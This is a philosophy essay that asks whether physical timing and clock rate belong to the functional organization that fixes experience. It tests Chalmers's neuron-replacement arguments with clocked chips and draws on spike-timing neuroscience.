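Weiskopf (2004), in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, distinguishes two forms of van Gelder and Port's argument. One is that time is continuous and the mind enters a new cognitive state at practically every instant, so any model with discrete steps misses infinitely many states. Weiskopf replies that the mind's physical nature does not imply that its cognitive state changes this often. In a fraction of a second, chemicals drift a little further across the gaps between neurons and muscle fibres contract imperceptibly, but these changes may leave the person's cognitive state unchanged. He adds that neurons send most of their messages as all-or-nothing spikes, probably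 partly because fine differences would get lost along the way.

The other form of the argument is that a system's performance depends on how long it spends in each state and how quickly it moves to the next. Weiskopf agrees with this, and also that time in a Turing machine is only order, so it makes no sense to ask how long the machine spent in state 209 or what state it was in between times 54 and 55. But he denies that theorists must classify mental states by duration just because duration matters to the organism. Although a listener has to parse one sentence before too many others arrive, a fast parse and a slow parse may be the same kind of mental process.

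Zenon Pylyshyn, as Weiskopf reports, applied this to mental arithmetic. Each time someone divides 256 by 16, the division takes some amount of time. Even if every possible being took exactly the same time, Pylyshyn would attribute the duration to the physical process that realizes the division, not to division as a type of mental event. He still thought reaction times were useful. If two procedures give the same answers but one requires more steps, slower answers are evidence that someone is using the longer one.

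A computational model can also predict reaction times if we add assumptions about how long its basic operations take. Dynamicists complain that we could choose these durations to fit any data. Weiskopf answers that other tasks involving the same operations constrain the choice, as do measurements of neurons. He also points out that some dynamical models don't specify all their durations either. Decision Field Theory, which describes how people weigh up uncertain options, includes a parameter *h* for the time it takes to compare one pair of anticipated consequences. Its developers, Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, fit *h* to the data.

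This is a good defence of computational psychology, but it is less helpful for questions about experience. Weiskopf relies on the idea that beings made of different materials can be in the same cognitive states even though they run at different speeds. His test for this is whether the same theoretical explanations apply to them. That seems reasonable for parsing or long division. But a fast brain and a slow one might pass the test and still have different experiences, because an explanation of what people do can leave out some of what determines how they feel.

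### Timing as part of implementation

In *Beyond Formal Structure*, Miłkowski (2011) agrees with Chalmers that implementation is a causal matter, but he thinks that the CSA omits causal facts on which cognitive scientists depend. He imagines a Turing machine made of steel and rubber whose worn-out head tears the paper tape. One cannot predict the tear from the corresponding CSA, because it does not include the wear of the parts. Similarly, a laptop that emulates an old Macintosh can fail because the emulator breaks, which cannot happen to a real Macintosh.

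Timing is another such omission. Miłkowski cites the classic mental rotation experiments, in which people take longer to compare two shapes the further one has been turned. Researchers had to measure reaction times to get these results. Miłkowski does not think a better formalism would solve the problem. Abstract state machines, for example, can describe algorithms at any level of detail, but like CSAs they are designed to describe the steps of a computation, not its exact timing. He is also doubtful about Chalmers's differential equations, partly because he knows of no universal model of analogue computation.

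Miłkowski's alternative is to require a complete causal description of the mechanism, one an engineer could use to build it. But he also accuses the dynamicists of confusing a formal model with its implementation when they argue that computation cannot explain the mind because Turing machines have no time dimension. In his view, a physical computation has its timing whether or not the formal model includes it.

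If we applied this requirement to functional organization, we would include far too much. A silicon chip wears out and fails differently from a neuron, so a brain with chips in it would never share the organization of the original, and we could not apply the principle to the replacement cases it was meant for. We might include timing and leave out wear, but we would need a reason to treat them differently. Miłkowski's argument does not provide one, since both help us discover how a mind works. He was proposing a standard for explanations in cognitive science, not a test of whether two systems have the same experiences.

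The mental rotation results also depend on comparisons between durations. If someone's brain ran at half speed, every response would take twice as long, but responses to larger angles would still take longer in the same proportions. An experimenter who knew about the slowdown would infer that the person was using the same procedure as before. Reaction times can therefore be good evidence of a system's organization without being part of it.

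### Deadlines and the Atari

Ritchie and Klein argue for the stronger claim that in real-time computing, correct timing is part of the task itself. In their *Pac-Man* example, the Atari's graphics chip was designed to draw backgrounds whose left and right halves were symmetrical, but Pac-Man does not eat the dots symmetrically. The program therefore stored the pattern for the left half of a line before the television's beam began to cross the screen, then replaced it with the pattern for the right half while the beam was crossing. Replacing it too late would make the right half wrong, and replacing it too early would spoil the left half.

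Engineers call a deadline "hard" if missing it means total failure, "firm" if occasional misses are acceptable but a late result is useless, and "soft" if a late result gradually loses its value. Ritchie and Klein classify the Atari's deadlines as hard. A program that produces the right pattern at the wrong time has failed, just as if it had produced the wrong pattern.

Ritchie and Klein argue that this reasoning does not make cost or beauty part of a computation, although engineers care about those too, because an adding machine can be ugly and expensive and still add correctly. A *Pac-Man* program that runs late, by contrast, does not draw the screen correctly.

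The objection that a deadline is just another output to specify also fails. If the machine only has to compute a pattern and the time it is due, a slow machine could output the correct pair an hour after the game had finished. If the pattern has to appear at the right moment, the description of the output includes physical time, which the objection was meant to avoid.

A better answer is to treat the television as part of the system. The beam's position is then a state of one component, and the deadline becomes a requirement about order. The pattern has to change after the beam finishes the left half of the line and before it starts the right half. A CSA for the console and the television together can include this requirement without mentioning microseconds, so the order-only reading can accommodate a hard deadline, at least in this case.

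We still need to know the speeds of the processor and the beam to explain how the program reliably keeps up, as Ritchie and Klein insist, but this does not show that the speeds are part of the organization. A computer chip also has to stay below a certain temperature to run its program reliably, and we do not count the temperature as part of the program. Speeds and temperatures can both be physical conditions that allow a system to have an organization.

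It would also be awkward to include deadlines in the organization that determines experience, because Ritchie and Klein hold that a device's deadlines depend on what it is connected to. Plugging the same console into a slower television would change its deadlines without changing anything inside the console. Likewise, two brains could match in every internal respect, including every duration in seconds, but have different deadlines because one lived among faster predators. If deadlines counted, these brains would have different organizations. The absolute-duration reading avoids this consequence because it concerns the durations of the system's own processes, so the argument from deadlines gives it little support.

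Ritchie and Klein suggest that the brain is an embedded computer, which has to meet real-time deadlines and work in step with other things. They infer that such computing is not medium-independent, because only some hardware is fast and predictable enough. They still regard it as multiply realizable, because more than one kind of hardware may qualify. They compare it to an engine's valve lifter, which can have different designs as long as they share certain physical features. By this standard, a silicon replacement for a neuron would have to keep up with its neighbours, but being made of silicon would not in itself disqualify it.

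### The letter and spirit of computational functionalism

Campero and colleagues discuss this kind of timing condition in their survey of 14 objections to consciousness in digital machines. Many of these are objections to computational functionalism, the view that computational organization determines consciousness. They classify each objection by whether it concerns the function a system computes, the algorithm it uses or its physical make-up, and by how much it would rule out if correct. They class "Physical time matters" as an objection about algorithms and give it the weakest of three grades, which is for objections that leave open the possibility that digital machines are conscious.

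They argue that a timing condition conflicts with the wording of some definitions of computational functionalism, because theorists usually define algorithms purely in terms of transitions between states. They think the condition still fits the spirit of the view, because it requires only a richer conception of computational processes. A digital machine could meet the condition by running at the right speed.

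In a footnote, Campero and colleagues compare a computer that runs an algorithm with a wall that has the algorithm's successive states drawn on it. The order of the states is the same in both, but the two seem to be different processes, and the difference is partly temporal. The order-only reading can still exclude the wall, which fails Chalmers's implementation condition because none of the drawings causes the next one and we could paint over any of them without affecting the rest. The example shows that implementing an algorithm requires events that cause later events, which takes some time, but not that the amount of time matters.

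Whether a timing condition fits computational functionalism depends on what we take functionalism's main idea to be. If it is that a mind can be made of any suitable material, the condition is largely compatible with it, since silicon can satisfy the condition. But functionalists such as Chalmers hold the stronger view that a system's mental properties depend on its abstract pattern of causal interaction, apart from any contribution by the environment. If two systems could share that whole pattern and have different experiences because one was slower, speed would affect experience independently of the pattern, which these functionalists deny that chemistry can do.

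## Replacing neurons with clocked parts

Chalmers's definitions do not settle whether functional organization includes durations, but his fading qualia and dancing qualia arguments for the principle give us another way to approach the question. In both, silicon chips take over the work of neurons while the person's functional organization stays the same, so we can ask which features of the neurons' timing the chips have to match. The chips he describes are digital, though he does not say how they keep time. Suppose they are clocked, so that each one changes state only at fixed ticks.

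### The fading qualia argument

The argument assumes that the principle of organizational invariance is false and draws out the consequences. In its example, Dave is at a basketball game. He hears the crowd shouting, sees the players' bright red and yellow uniforms and has a throbbing headache.

1. Suppose that Robot, a functional isomorph of Dave with chips in place of neurons, has no experiences.
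2. A series of systems leads from Dave to Robot. Each has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last, and all of them share Dave's organization.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either stops abruptly or fades by degrees.
4. It is implausible that it stops abruptly.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle, Joe, is conscious and rational but has only faint experiences, which he believes to be as vivid as Dave's.
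6. It is implausible that a conscious and rational being could be so wrong about his own experiences.
7. So Robot probably has experiences after all.

If experience stopped abruptly, replacing a single neuron would take the system from rich experience to none. We could switch back and forth between that neuron and its chip and make the experience blink on and off. Chalmers thinks this would require a jump in the laws of nature unlike any we know, and that any particular place for the jump, such as the halfway point, would be arbitrary.

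Joe's situation is also strange. He complains about the noise when he hears only a distant rumble, and he praises the bright uniforms when he sees a tepid pink. When experience fades in ordinary life, as when we fall asleep, our abilities fade too, but Joe can still tell apart every shade that Dave can.

John Searle described a different outcome, in which the patient realizes in horror that he is going blind while his voice calmly keeps reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not come to realize this, because a new belief has to show up in how a system works, and Joe's neurons and chips are doing exactly what Dave's neurons do.

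### Which spikes come out, and when

According to Chalmers, swapping a neuron for a chip leaves the organization unchanged as long as the chip has "the right input/output function". This might mean only that the chip sends the same spikes as the neuron in response to the same inputs, or also that it sends them at the same times.

We can test the weaker interpretation on neuron C from the coincidence circuit, where the spikes from A and B arrived at 5 and 5.5 ms. Suppose C sends a spike at 6.5 ms, 1 ms after the second arrival, and it reaches neuron D 2 ms later, at 8.5 ms. D also receives a spike from neuron E at 8.2 ms. Like C, D responds only to spikes that arrive within 1 ms of each other, so it fires.

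Now replace C with a chip that responds to the same inputs with the same spikes, but 3 ms late. Its spike reaches D at 11.5 ms, long after E's, and D stays silent. The chip's output is correct by the weaker standard, but its delay has put D, a living neuron, in a different state. A dependence has changed, as it did when A's delay grew, so this brain no longer has Dave's organization even on the order-only reading. As long as a chip has living neighbours, its input/output function has to include the timing of its spikes.

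It also has to include when the spikes arrive. The chip must distinguish a 0.5 ms gap between two spikes from a 3 ms gap, which it can do only if its ticks have a known length in physical time. If it keeps a record of the first spike for ten ticks of 0.1 ms, the record lasts the required 1 ms. If the ticks stretched to 0.2 ms, the record would last 2 ms and the chip would respond to pairs of spikes that C would not respond to.

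A small error can matter too. If the chip is only 0.2 ms late, D still fires in the case above. If E's spike had arrived at 7.6 ms, however, D would have fired with the living C but not with the chip, because the gap grows from 0.9 to 1.1 ms. The chip would therefore need perfect timing to match C in every possible run, unless living neurons are themselves so irregular that such a small error doesn't matter. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, objects that small differences in timing would remain and accumulate, so these arguments depend on some tolerance for timing errors.

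At every stage of the series, signals between chips and living neurons must arrive on time. Signals to and from the body must also arrive on time, because Chalmers keeps the system connected to its senses and muscles throughout. Even the demons he imagines in place of neurons would have to respond within about a millisecond as long as any neurons remained.

Ned Block doubts that chips could do the work of neurons fast enough. In a passage quoted by Godfrey-Smith, he lists the slow spread of chemical signals through the fluid around neurons among the processes that may be "difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space". He then sets the doubt aside for the sake of argument. Chalmers does not think such practical obstacles matter. A lack of room in the skull for a fast enough chip would have little bearing on whether experience depends on organization. And if no chip could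 do a neuron's job even in principle, there would be no silicon isomorphs for the invariance principle to apply to.

### What the chip can do between its inputs and outputs

A chip that replaces C has 1 ms between the arrival of the second spike and the time its own spike is due. Nothing outside the chip depends on how it uses that time. It could work steadily until the deadline, or finish immediately and wait.

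We can also use slow or fast ticks in a chip that registers each incoming spike at the next tick and sends its own spike a fixed number of ticks later.

| | 10,000 ticks per second | 1,000,000 ticks per second |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a tick | 0.1 ms | 0.001 ms |
| How long it keeps a record of a spike | 10 ticks | 1,000 ticks |
| Delay before it sends its own spike | 10 ticks | 1,000 ticks |
| Lateness caused by waiting for a tick | less than 0.1 ms | less than 0.001 ms |

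The timing of the two chips' outputs matches to within 0.1 ms, although one chip goes through a hundred times as many steps. Its faster clock does not make its outputs come sooner. A 5 ms tick would be too long here, because two spikes 0.5 ms apart and two spikes 3 ms apart could each fall within a single tick.

The chips are less constrained as they replace larger groups of neurons. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, Chalmers removes the devices that converted between electrical or chemical signals and digital ones, and links the chips directly. Only chips at the edge of the silicon region still have to exchange signals with living cells.

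For example, suppose each neuron in a chain of ten passes on a spike after 2 ms, so the spike takes 20 ms to get through. Ten chips in their place could pass it along in a hundredth of a millisecond, and the last chip could hold it so that a living neuron at the end of the chain would receive it at the usual time. If another living neuron sends the fifth chip a signal at 9 ms that can block the spike, the first four chips can still run ahead, but the fifth has to wait for that signal. So a step can't happen until the signals it needs from living cells have arrived, and it must happen in time for the chips' output to reach living cells on schedule.

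When the chips run ahead, the ratios between the durations inside the chain change. Each neuron in the original took a tenth of the total time, but the last chip now takes nearly all of it. On the relative-duration reading, Dave and the hybrid, Joe, therefore have different organizations, so the principle would not imply that they have the same experiences. The fading qualia argument still applies, because it requires only that Joe's abilities and judgements match Dave's. They match because every living neuron and every muscle receives its signals on time. If the argument is sound, it shows that experience can stay the same even when the relative durations inside the silicon region change.

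### The fading argument with a clock

The argument also applies to the view that experience requires parts that change continuously, or at least whenever their inputs do, and that a brain of clocked chips would therefore feel nothing. We start with Dave and replace his neurons with clocked chips one at a time, reaching Joe halfway through. If the view is right, either Joe's experience has faded without his noticing or it will vanish with the next chip, and both outcomes are as implausible as before.

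Each step in this series replaces both living tissue with silicon and continuous change with ticks. To isolate the effect of the clock, we could first replace all the neurons with clockless chips, then replace those with clocked ones. Every part would be silicon throughout the second stage. Anyone who accepts that experience survives the first stage has to explain why it would dim in the second when half the chips are clocked. But those who think silicon abolishes experience will say that none remained by then.

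We can also keep the clock and gradually lower its rate from a million ticks per second to ten thousand. All the systems in this series send their signals within the timing tolerance, so the argument applies to them too.

### The dancing qualia argument

The fading qualia argument addresses whether an isomorph has experiences, but doesn't settle whether they are the same as the original's. If Robot saw blue where Dave sees red, the systems in between might see intermediate colours just as vividly, without being badly wrong about anything. Chalmers has a second argument to address this case.

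1. Suppose that Dave sees red when he looks at an apple and that his silicon isomorph sees blue.
2. If we replace his brain a tenth at a time, at least two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue.
3. Let Dave be the first of these two systems. We build the circuit that distinguishes the second, install it in his head as a backup, and add a switch that decides which circuit affects the rest of his brain.
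4. When we flip the switch, his experience changes from red to something like blue.
5. His organization is the same as it would have been without the flip, so he does not notice, however often we flip the switch.
6. It is implausible that someone rational could pay full attention to such a change and fail to notice it.
7. So the isomorphs probably have the same kind of experience.

Suppose the backup is a clocked circuit with ticks of 0.1 ms. Both circuits always receive the same inputs, so they stay in corresponding states, but only one sends signals to the rest of the brain. If the living circuit sends a spike at 12.34 ms, the clocked one sends its version at the next tick, at 12.4 ms. Switching from living to clocked between those times would send the spike twice, and switching the other way would lose it. We can avoid both errors by switching each outgoing line separately, when neither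 circuit is about to use it. The rest of the brain then receives the same spikes, at most 0.1 ms late.

If continuous change inside the circuit mattered to the colour Dave sees, his experience would dance between red and blue while he calmly described a red apple. Chalmers would say we have no reason to believe this. He adds that if such implementation details did matter, our own experiences might be dancing all the time, because the molecules in our neurons constantly change without altering the neurons' roles. The timing of events inside a neuron presumably also varies slightly from spike to spike.

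We can isolate the effect of tick rate better by installing two silicon circuits, one running at ten thousand ticks per second and the other at a million. They are made of the same material, do the same job and send their spikes at nearly the same moments, so flipping the switch between them changes the number of steps a hundredfold and hardly anything else. If the original argument works, this version should too, and tick rate would then make no noticeable difference to what Dave experiences.

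Chalmers accepts that his argument does not rule out slight changes in experience that nobody could notice, such as a shift from one dark red to the next or a change at the unattended edge of the visual field. He finds it hard to see why these would be possible but larger changes would not.

A loophole that matters more for clocks comes from Mogensen's note on swapping a single neuron back and forth. Some psychologists think ordinary experience consists of separate frames with gaps between them. If so, we would not expect to notice the gaps, because we are not conscious during them. The dancing qualia argument concerns changes that happen while the person is conscious throughout, so it cannot rule out that a clocked mind has no experience between ticks. This is unlikely in a brain with only a few chips, because the neurons never all stand still at once.

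Within these limits, the two arguments support the claim that a clock inside the parts makes no difference to experience when the parts' signals arrive on time. They do not apply to a system whose signals arrive at different times, because we could not connect a piece of it to Dave's brain without disrupting the brain.

### The end of the series

Once the last neuron has been replaced, no connection inside the head has to match the timing of a living cell. The chips still have to match one another's timing, but they could do this at any common speed. Only their interactions with the body and the world require a particular speed. These timing requirements are often looser, since Dave can clap a tenth of a second late without consequence, but some are as strict as those for an owl locating a mouse by sound.

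Suppose the chips share one clock and we halve its rate. While half the neurons were still alive, this would have disrupted the brain, because every chip would have sent its spikes late and failed to distinguish spikes that arrived together from spikes that nearly did. Once all the neurons have been replaced, the chips slow down together and each still receives its signals at the right tick. Timing problems then arise at the eyes and muscles, as they did for the slowed batter, but they disappear if the body and the world slow down too.

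The last system in the series could therefore run at half speed, but every system in the series runs at normal speed. Chalmers makes an exception for isomorphs much faster or slower than the original. The series doesn't show that Robot would keep Dave's experiences if we slowed its clock, so that claim would need a separate argument.

Replacing the last neurons also removes a reason for confidence about the gaps between clock ticks. In a brain with both neurons and chips, something is always changing, but chips that share a clock may all hold their states during those gaps.

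### Does the argument beg the question?

Chalmers describes Joe as a rational being with no "functional pathology" because Joe is Dave's isomorph. Block thinks this assumes what Chalmers has to prove. As Mogensen reports the objection, the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are failing completely, and most of us would call that a pathology. Joe counts as healthy only if we have already decided that functional organization is the standard of health. Godfrey-Smith more or less endorses a broader version of the objection, in which unchanged behaviour cannot show that experience is unchanged, because that is the point in dispute.

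Schwitzgebel (2026) explains in *AI and Consciousness* that Joe's testimony would not show whether he is still conscious, because the replacement guarantees that he will go on making his reports either way, whatever causes them. The same applies to clocked chips. If they dimmed Dave's experience, he would still call the uniforms bright, so we can't learn from his report whether they did. This counts against Chalmers's remark that, if someone performed the switching experiment on him, his report of constant red would be hard to dispute as evidence.

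Chalmers's main argument depends on a generalization from ordinary people, not on the reports. The generalization is that conscious beings can judge their experiences fairly accurately when they are attentive and rational. In a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Phillips (2020) reports that Block cites a counterexample, patients who are paralysed on one side and systematically deny it. Chalmers answers a similar objection about blind people who insist that they can see. He replies that their way of forming beliefs is impaired, whereas Joe is sensible in conversation and draws normal inferences. We can check this without assuming that functionalism is true.

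I doubt this reply would satisfy Block, since Joe could reason perfectly well about everything except his own experience. The argument is therefore weak against someone with an independent reason to think that the replacement damages experience. Block believes he has one in the case of silicon. Godfrey-Smith reports Block's suggestion that consciousness may depend on the way nervous systems keep converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back. But this suggestion is about how signals travel and gives no reason to think that clock ticks would damage experience. Every creature we know to be conscious also lacks a central clock of this kind, but these creatures share many other features, and we would need a reason to single this one out.

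A critic might instead say that the ticks belong to the organization at a finer level than neurons. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), which discusses Block's recent work, points out that anything that fills a functional role does so through causal roles at a lower level, so the dispute may be about which level matters. If the relevant level lies inside the neuron, a clocked chip may not be an isomorph, and the principle would not imply that it preserves experience. But the arguments would still raise the problem of Joe, who judges and behaves exactly as Dave does.

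### A change of experience or an experience of change

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) raise a separate problem for the dancing qualia argument in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*. They imagine a man called Bob with a living visual cortex, a silicon duplicate and a switch that connects one or the other. The whole system is called "CarboBob" when the living cortex is connected and "SiliBob" when the silicon one is. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue, so flipping the switch produces a change of experience. They argue that it does not follow that either of them experiences a change, and that Bob's failure to notice would be implausible only if one of them did.

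To notice a change, Bob has to compare what he sees now with what he remembers. Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that remembering a colour uses some of the same parts of the visual cortex as seeing it. After the flip, SiliBob both sees the apple as blue and remembers it as blue, so to him it seems always to have been blue. They add a case in which each flip destroys the entire brain and creates a copy in the other material. The new brain would be the same even if no earlier brain had existed, so its owner has no reason to notice a change.

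The distinction is a good one, and Chalmers moves quickly from the first kind of change to the second. But the alternative also has problems. If Bob is one person throughout, he is completely wrong about what he saw a second ago, which is not much better than being wrong about what he sees now. If he is two people, replacing a small part of his brain was enough to create a new person. Chalmers limits the circuit to about a tenth of the brain, or a quarter at most, because he agrees that a much larger swap might do this. Van Heuveln and colleagues prefer to speak only of physical systems and not count persons, but this does not remove the false memory if the person survives.

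The two-system description is harder to apply if we flip the switch a hundred times a second. Schwitzgebel lists, as a possibly essential feature of consciousness, that every experience seems to last at least a fraction of a second. If experiences must last that long, neither CarboBob nor SiliBob would stay connected long enough to have a whole one. A critic could answer that the rapidly switched brain is a third system with its own experiences, and I do not see how to rule this out.

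When the circuits differ in tick rate, the objection works only if Bob would acquire different memories, or become someone else, because one circuit took more steps to reach the same results. This seems less likely than the same claim about silicon and flesh, but the logical gap remains. The fading qualia argument avoids the gap because it does not require anyone to notice a change. Mogensen notes that Chalmers originally thought the dancing qualia argument was more powerful than the fading qualia argument but has since changed his mind.

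### Vague boundaries

Mogensen tries to resist the fading qualia argument without supposing that Joe is wrong about a faint experience. He starts from the biological view that an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity, as water is a particular substance. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle in which gold gradually replaces the bronze. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else.

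Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience of the game, but he definitely has no other experience, such as a tepid pink one. No conscious being at any stage of the replacement is mistaken about how things seem to him, and there is no definite point at which experience disappears.

This works only if the experience is either conscious as a whole or not conscious at all. If we first replaced all the neurons that process vision, we might expect Joe to keep his hearing and lose his sight without noticing. Mogensen therefore assumes that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. He admits that this is controversial and that one can reject it without begging the question against biological views. Chalmers broadly accepts holism about experience, which makes it harder for him to object, but he also doubts that there can be borderline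 cases of consciousness.

In a comment on Mogensen's paper, an Effective Altruism Forum user suggests another reply. Introspection responds only to causal structure, so a brain and its simulation would form the same beliefs about their experiences. It would be a surprising coincidence if only one of them had experiences. A biological theorist can answer that the simulation has those beliefs because we copied them from the brain. But this does not explain why the brain's beliefs are true if it would have formed them with or without experience.

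Someone who thinks that clocks matter could borrow Mogensen's strategy and say that experience is a pattern of clockless activity, and that it becomes a borderline case as we add clocked chips. But Mogensen gives no reason to believe this. On his own view, the amount of living tissue matters, and changing a chip's tick rate does not change that amount.

We can also add ticks without replacing any neurons. Suppose a gate on each of Dave's axons holds every spike until the next tick, at most 0.1 ms later. His neurons now communicate only at ticks, but they are all still alive, so this is clearly brain activity. The test is weaker than a full replacement because the cells still change continuously between ticks. But if Dave keeps praising the bright uniforms, the vagueness of "brain" gives us no reason to doubt that he sees them as he did before.

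## How closely the timing must match

Both replacement arguments must tolerate some error in timing, because a chip that sends its spike even 0.2 ms late can stop a living neuron from firing. Godfrey-Smith thinks that no replacement could match the original exactly, and that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate of a brain makes no sense, though philosophers have become used to talking about one. We can describe what part of a brain does in coarse or fine detail, and at a fine enough level two physically different systems will always differ somewhere, so they can only be more or less functionally similar.

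Timing is Godfrey-Smith's simplest example. In older functionalist discussions, a table of states or a network only had to get things done eventually, much as Microsoft Word runs on both fast and slow computers. But if a process takes a millisecond longer in one system than in another, the two systems differ. Godfrey-Smith thinks the question of how exact a "perfect" duplicate's timing must be is ill-posed. He adds that if the longer process is the basis of an experience, the extra millisecond is a difference in experience too.

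He then applies this to the replacement arguments. As chips take over from neurons, small differences accumulate and change the details of the system's behaviour. We therefore have no reason to think that experience stays the same. It could change "first a little, then a lot". He concludes that these arguments don't establish that a computer can reproduce everything that matters, though he doesn't claim that it never could.

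Chalmers replied by citing a passage from his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). There he argues, as he also did in defending discrete models, that a duplicate need only do what the brain might have done if its background noise had been slightly different. If, for example, noise makes anything finer than one part in 10<sup>10</sup> irrelevant, we could build a model accurate to one part in 10<sup>20</sup> to be safe, and even simulate the noise. He concludes that when we want to duplicate cognitive capacities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing".

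The same reasoning applies to spikes. If noise means the living C could send its spike at any time between 6 and 7 ms, a chip that sends it at 6.7 ms is doing something C could have done.

Godfrey-Smith accepts that noise has this role in living systems but counts it as one more functional difference between them and their duplicates. He also points out that neurons keep changing as a result of their own activity and don't respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice. If we compare a neuron and a chip on a single operation, we miss effects that compound over time.

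### How repeatable spikes are

How much difference in timing the noise reply allows depends on how much spike timing already varies. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) measured this variation in slices of rat cortex. They used drugs to block signals from other cells, then repeatedly injected the same current into a neuron.

When the current was constant for 0.9 seconds, the time of the first spike varied with a standard deviation of about 0.6 ms. By the last spike, the standard deviation had grown to 31 ms, because small variations in each interval had added up. When the current instead fluctuated as natural input does, with exactly the same fluctuations on every trial, the spikes stayed precise throughout. In the most reliable set of trials from each of ten neurons, almost all the spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation of less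 than 1 ms. Slower fluctuations made the timing less precise, and occasionally a spike appeared, disappeared or moved by tens of milliseconds.

So late in a train of spikes, an error of 5 ms would be normal under constant current but far outside the usual range under fluctuating current. Godfrey-Smith claims that small differences accumulate. In this experiment they did under constant current, but fluctuating current kept realigning the spikes.

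Mainen and Sejnowski deliberately left out the noise that arises at synapses, the junctions between neurons. *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* includes it in a detailed computer model of a hippocampal neuron. Random opening and closing of the channels in the cell's membrane shifted spikes by only 0.02 to 0.15 ms. Randomness in whether a synapse releases its chemical signal had a much larger effect, 2.5 ms on average. With all the noise sources included, precision averaged about 3 ms, but ranged from 0.2 ms when the neuron's voltage was rising steeply to 10 ms when it was changing very slowly.

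Precise timing also occurs in awake animals. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief, millisecond-scale periods after a whisker touched something, and the responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible. In *Spike reliability is cell type specific and shapes excitation and inhibition*, Russo, Stanley and Najafi (2025) report that reliability depends on cell type.

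The tolerance can change abruptly within one neuron. *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points* describes experiments that gradually varied the strength of a fluctuating current. Spike times were stable over wide ranges of strength, but at certain values a small change in strength shifted them substantially. Near one of these values, a tiny error in a chip could substantially change when a spike occurs, but so could a tiny amount of noise.

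It is also hard to tell how much of the variation is noise. A neuron may respond differently to two identical touches because the animal was paying more attention to one of them. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* notes that much of the variation in spike times is unexplained, and that neuroscientists still disagree about whether the number of spikes or their timing carries the information. If the neuron's responses vary for a reason, a chip that varied its responses at random would respond wrongly even if it stayed within the measured range.

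### What one extra spike does

A timing error matters more if the network amplifies it. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in the whisker area of a living rat's cortex. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 more spikes in the neurons it connects to. From this they calculated that each neuron's voltage must fluctuate by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. They call these fluctuations pure noise.

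London and colleagues conclude that a brain this noisy can compute reliably only if it uses firing rates, or if many inputs arrive almost at once and cause a large, sudden rise in voltage. They rarely saw such rises, so they think the cortex mainly uses rates. Grimaldi's simulated chain of neuron groups relies on inputs that arrive almost at once.

Godfrey-Smith can use this result to argue that one wrong spike from a chip quickly leads to dozens more, while Chalmers can argue from it that a brain already so noisy cannot depend on the exact timing of most of its spikes.

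More recent work suggests that these knock-on effects are not only noise. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used light to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of awake mice, typically adding between one and seven spikes. Within 132 ms, about 15% of the neighbouring neurons they recorded had increased their firing, and fewer than 1% had decreased it. A computer program could identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of the other neurons far more often than by chance, so the extra activity carried information about where it had started. But the microscope took one reading every 22 ms, so the experiment does not show what happens when a spike is a fraction of a millisecond late.

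In *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability* (2018), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues repeatedly simulated a small region of cortex from identical starting states. Any noise, and even disturbances too small to cause a spike, made the runs diverge until they were highly dissimilar. But input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, could overcome this divergence and produce reliably timed spikes. A fuller account of the work, *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, concludes that cortical circuits can time spikes to the millisecond even while most of their activity is chaotic.

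These simulations suggest that a chip's tiny errors would soon make the activity in Dave's brain diverge from what it would otherwise have been. But the random release of a chemical at a single synapse would do the same in a brain with no chips. If such divergence changed the organization, two possible futures of the same living brain would have different organizations. Godfrey-Smith's objection therefore succeeds only if the chips' tendencies differ from the neurons' and these differences build up.

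### Errors that cancel out and errors that build up

Adding noise to the earlier example shows how this might happen. The spikes reached neuron D 0.9 ms apart with the living C and 1.1 ms apart with the chip, and D's limit was 1 ms. Suppose the gap is instead normally distributed around these averages, with a standard deviation of 1 ms. D then fires about 51% of the time with the living C and about 44% with the chip.

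The noise has made the error much less drastic but has not removed it. C could have given any single response that the chip gives, yet D now fires less often. Similarly, a loaded die lands only on numbers that a fair die could land on. The chip therefore has to stay within the range of natural variation and also produce each response about as often as the neuron would.

Learning could make a small bias more serious. Many synapses become stronger if a spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weaker if it arrives just after. Suppose the spikes from C are equally likely to arrive before and after D fires, again with a standard deviation of 1 ms. If a chip makes them all 0.2 ms late, only about 42% arrive before D fires. The synapse, which had been stable, may now gradually weaken. This is a clear case of the compounding Godfrey-Smith has in mind, which would not show up in any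 single operation.

However, the chip can easily correct a constant bias by starting each response 0.2 ms earlier. The remaining error comes from rounding spikes to the nearest tick, and it is as likely to be early as late. If the spikes are spread evenly between ticks, the standard deviation of this error is the tick length divided by √12. We can combine this with a natural standard deviation of 1 ms to find how much a clock adds to the total variation.

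| Tick length | Standard deviation of rounding error | Increase in total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 0.03 ms | 0.04% |
| 0.7 ms | 0.20 ms | 2% |
| 1 ms | 0.29 ms | 4% |
| 5 ms | 1.44 ms | 76% |

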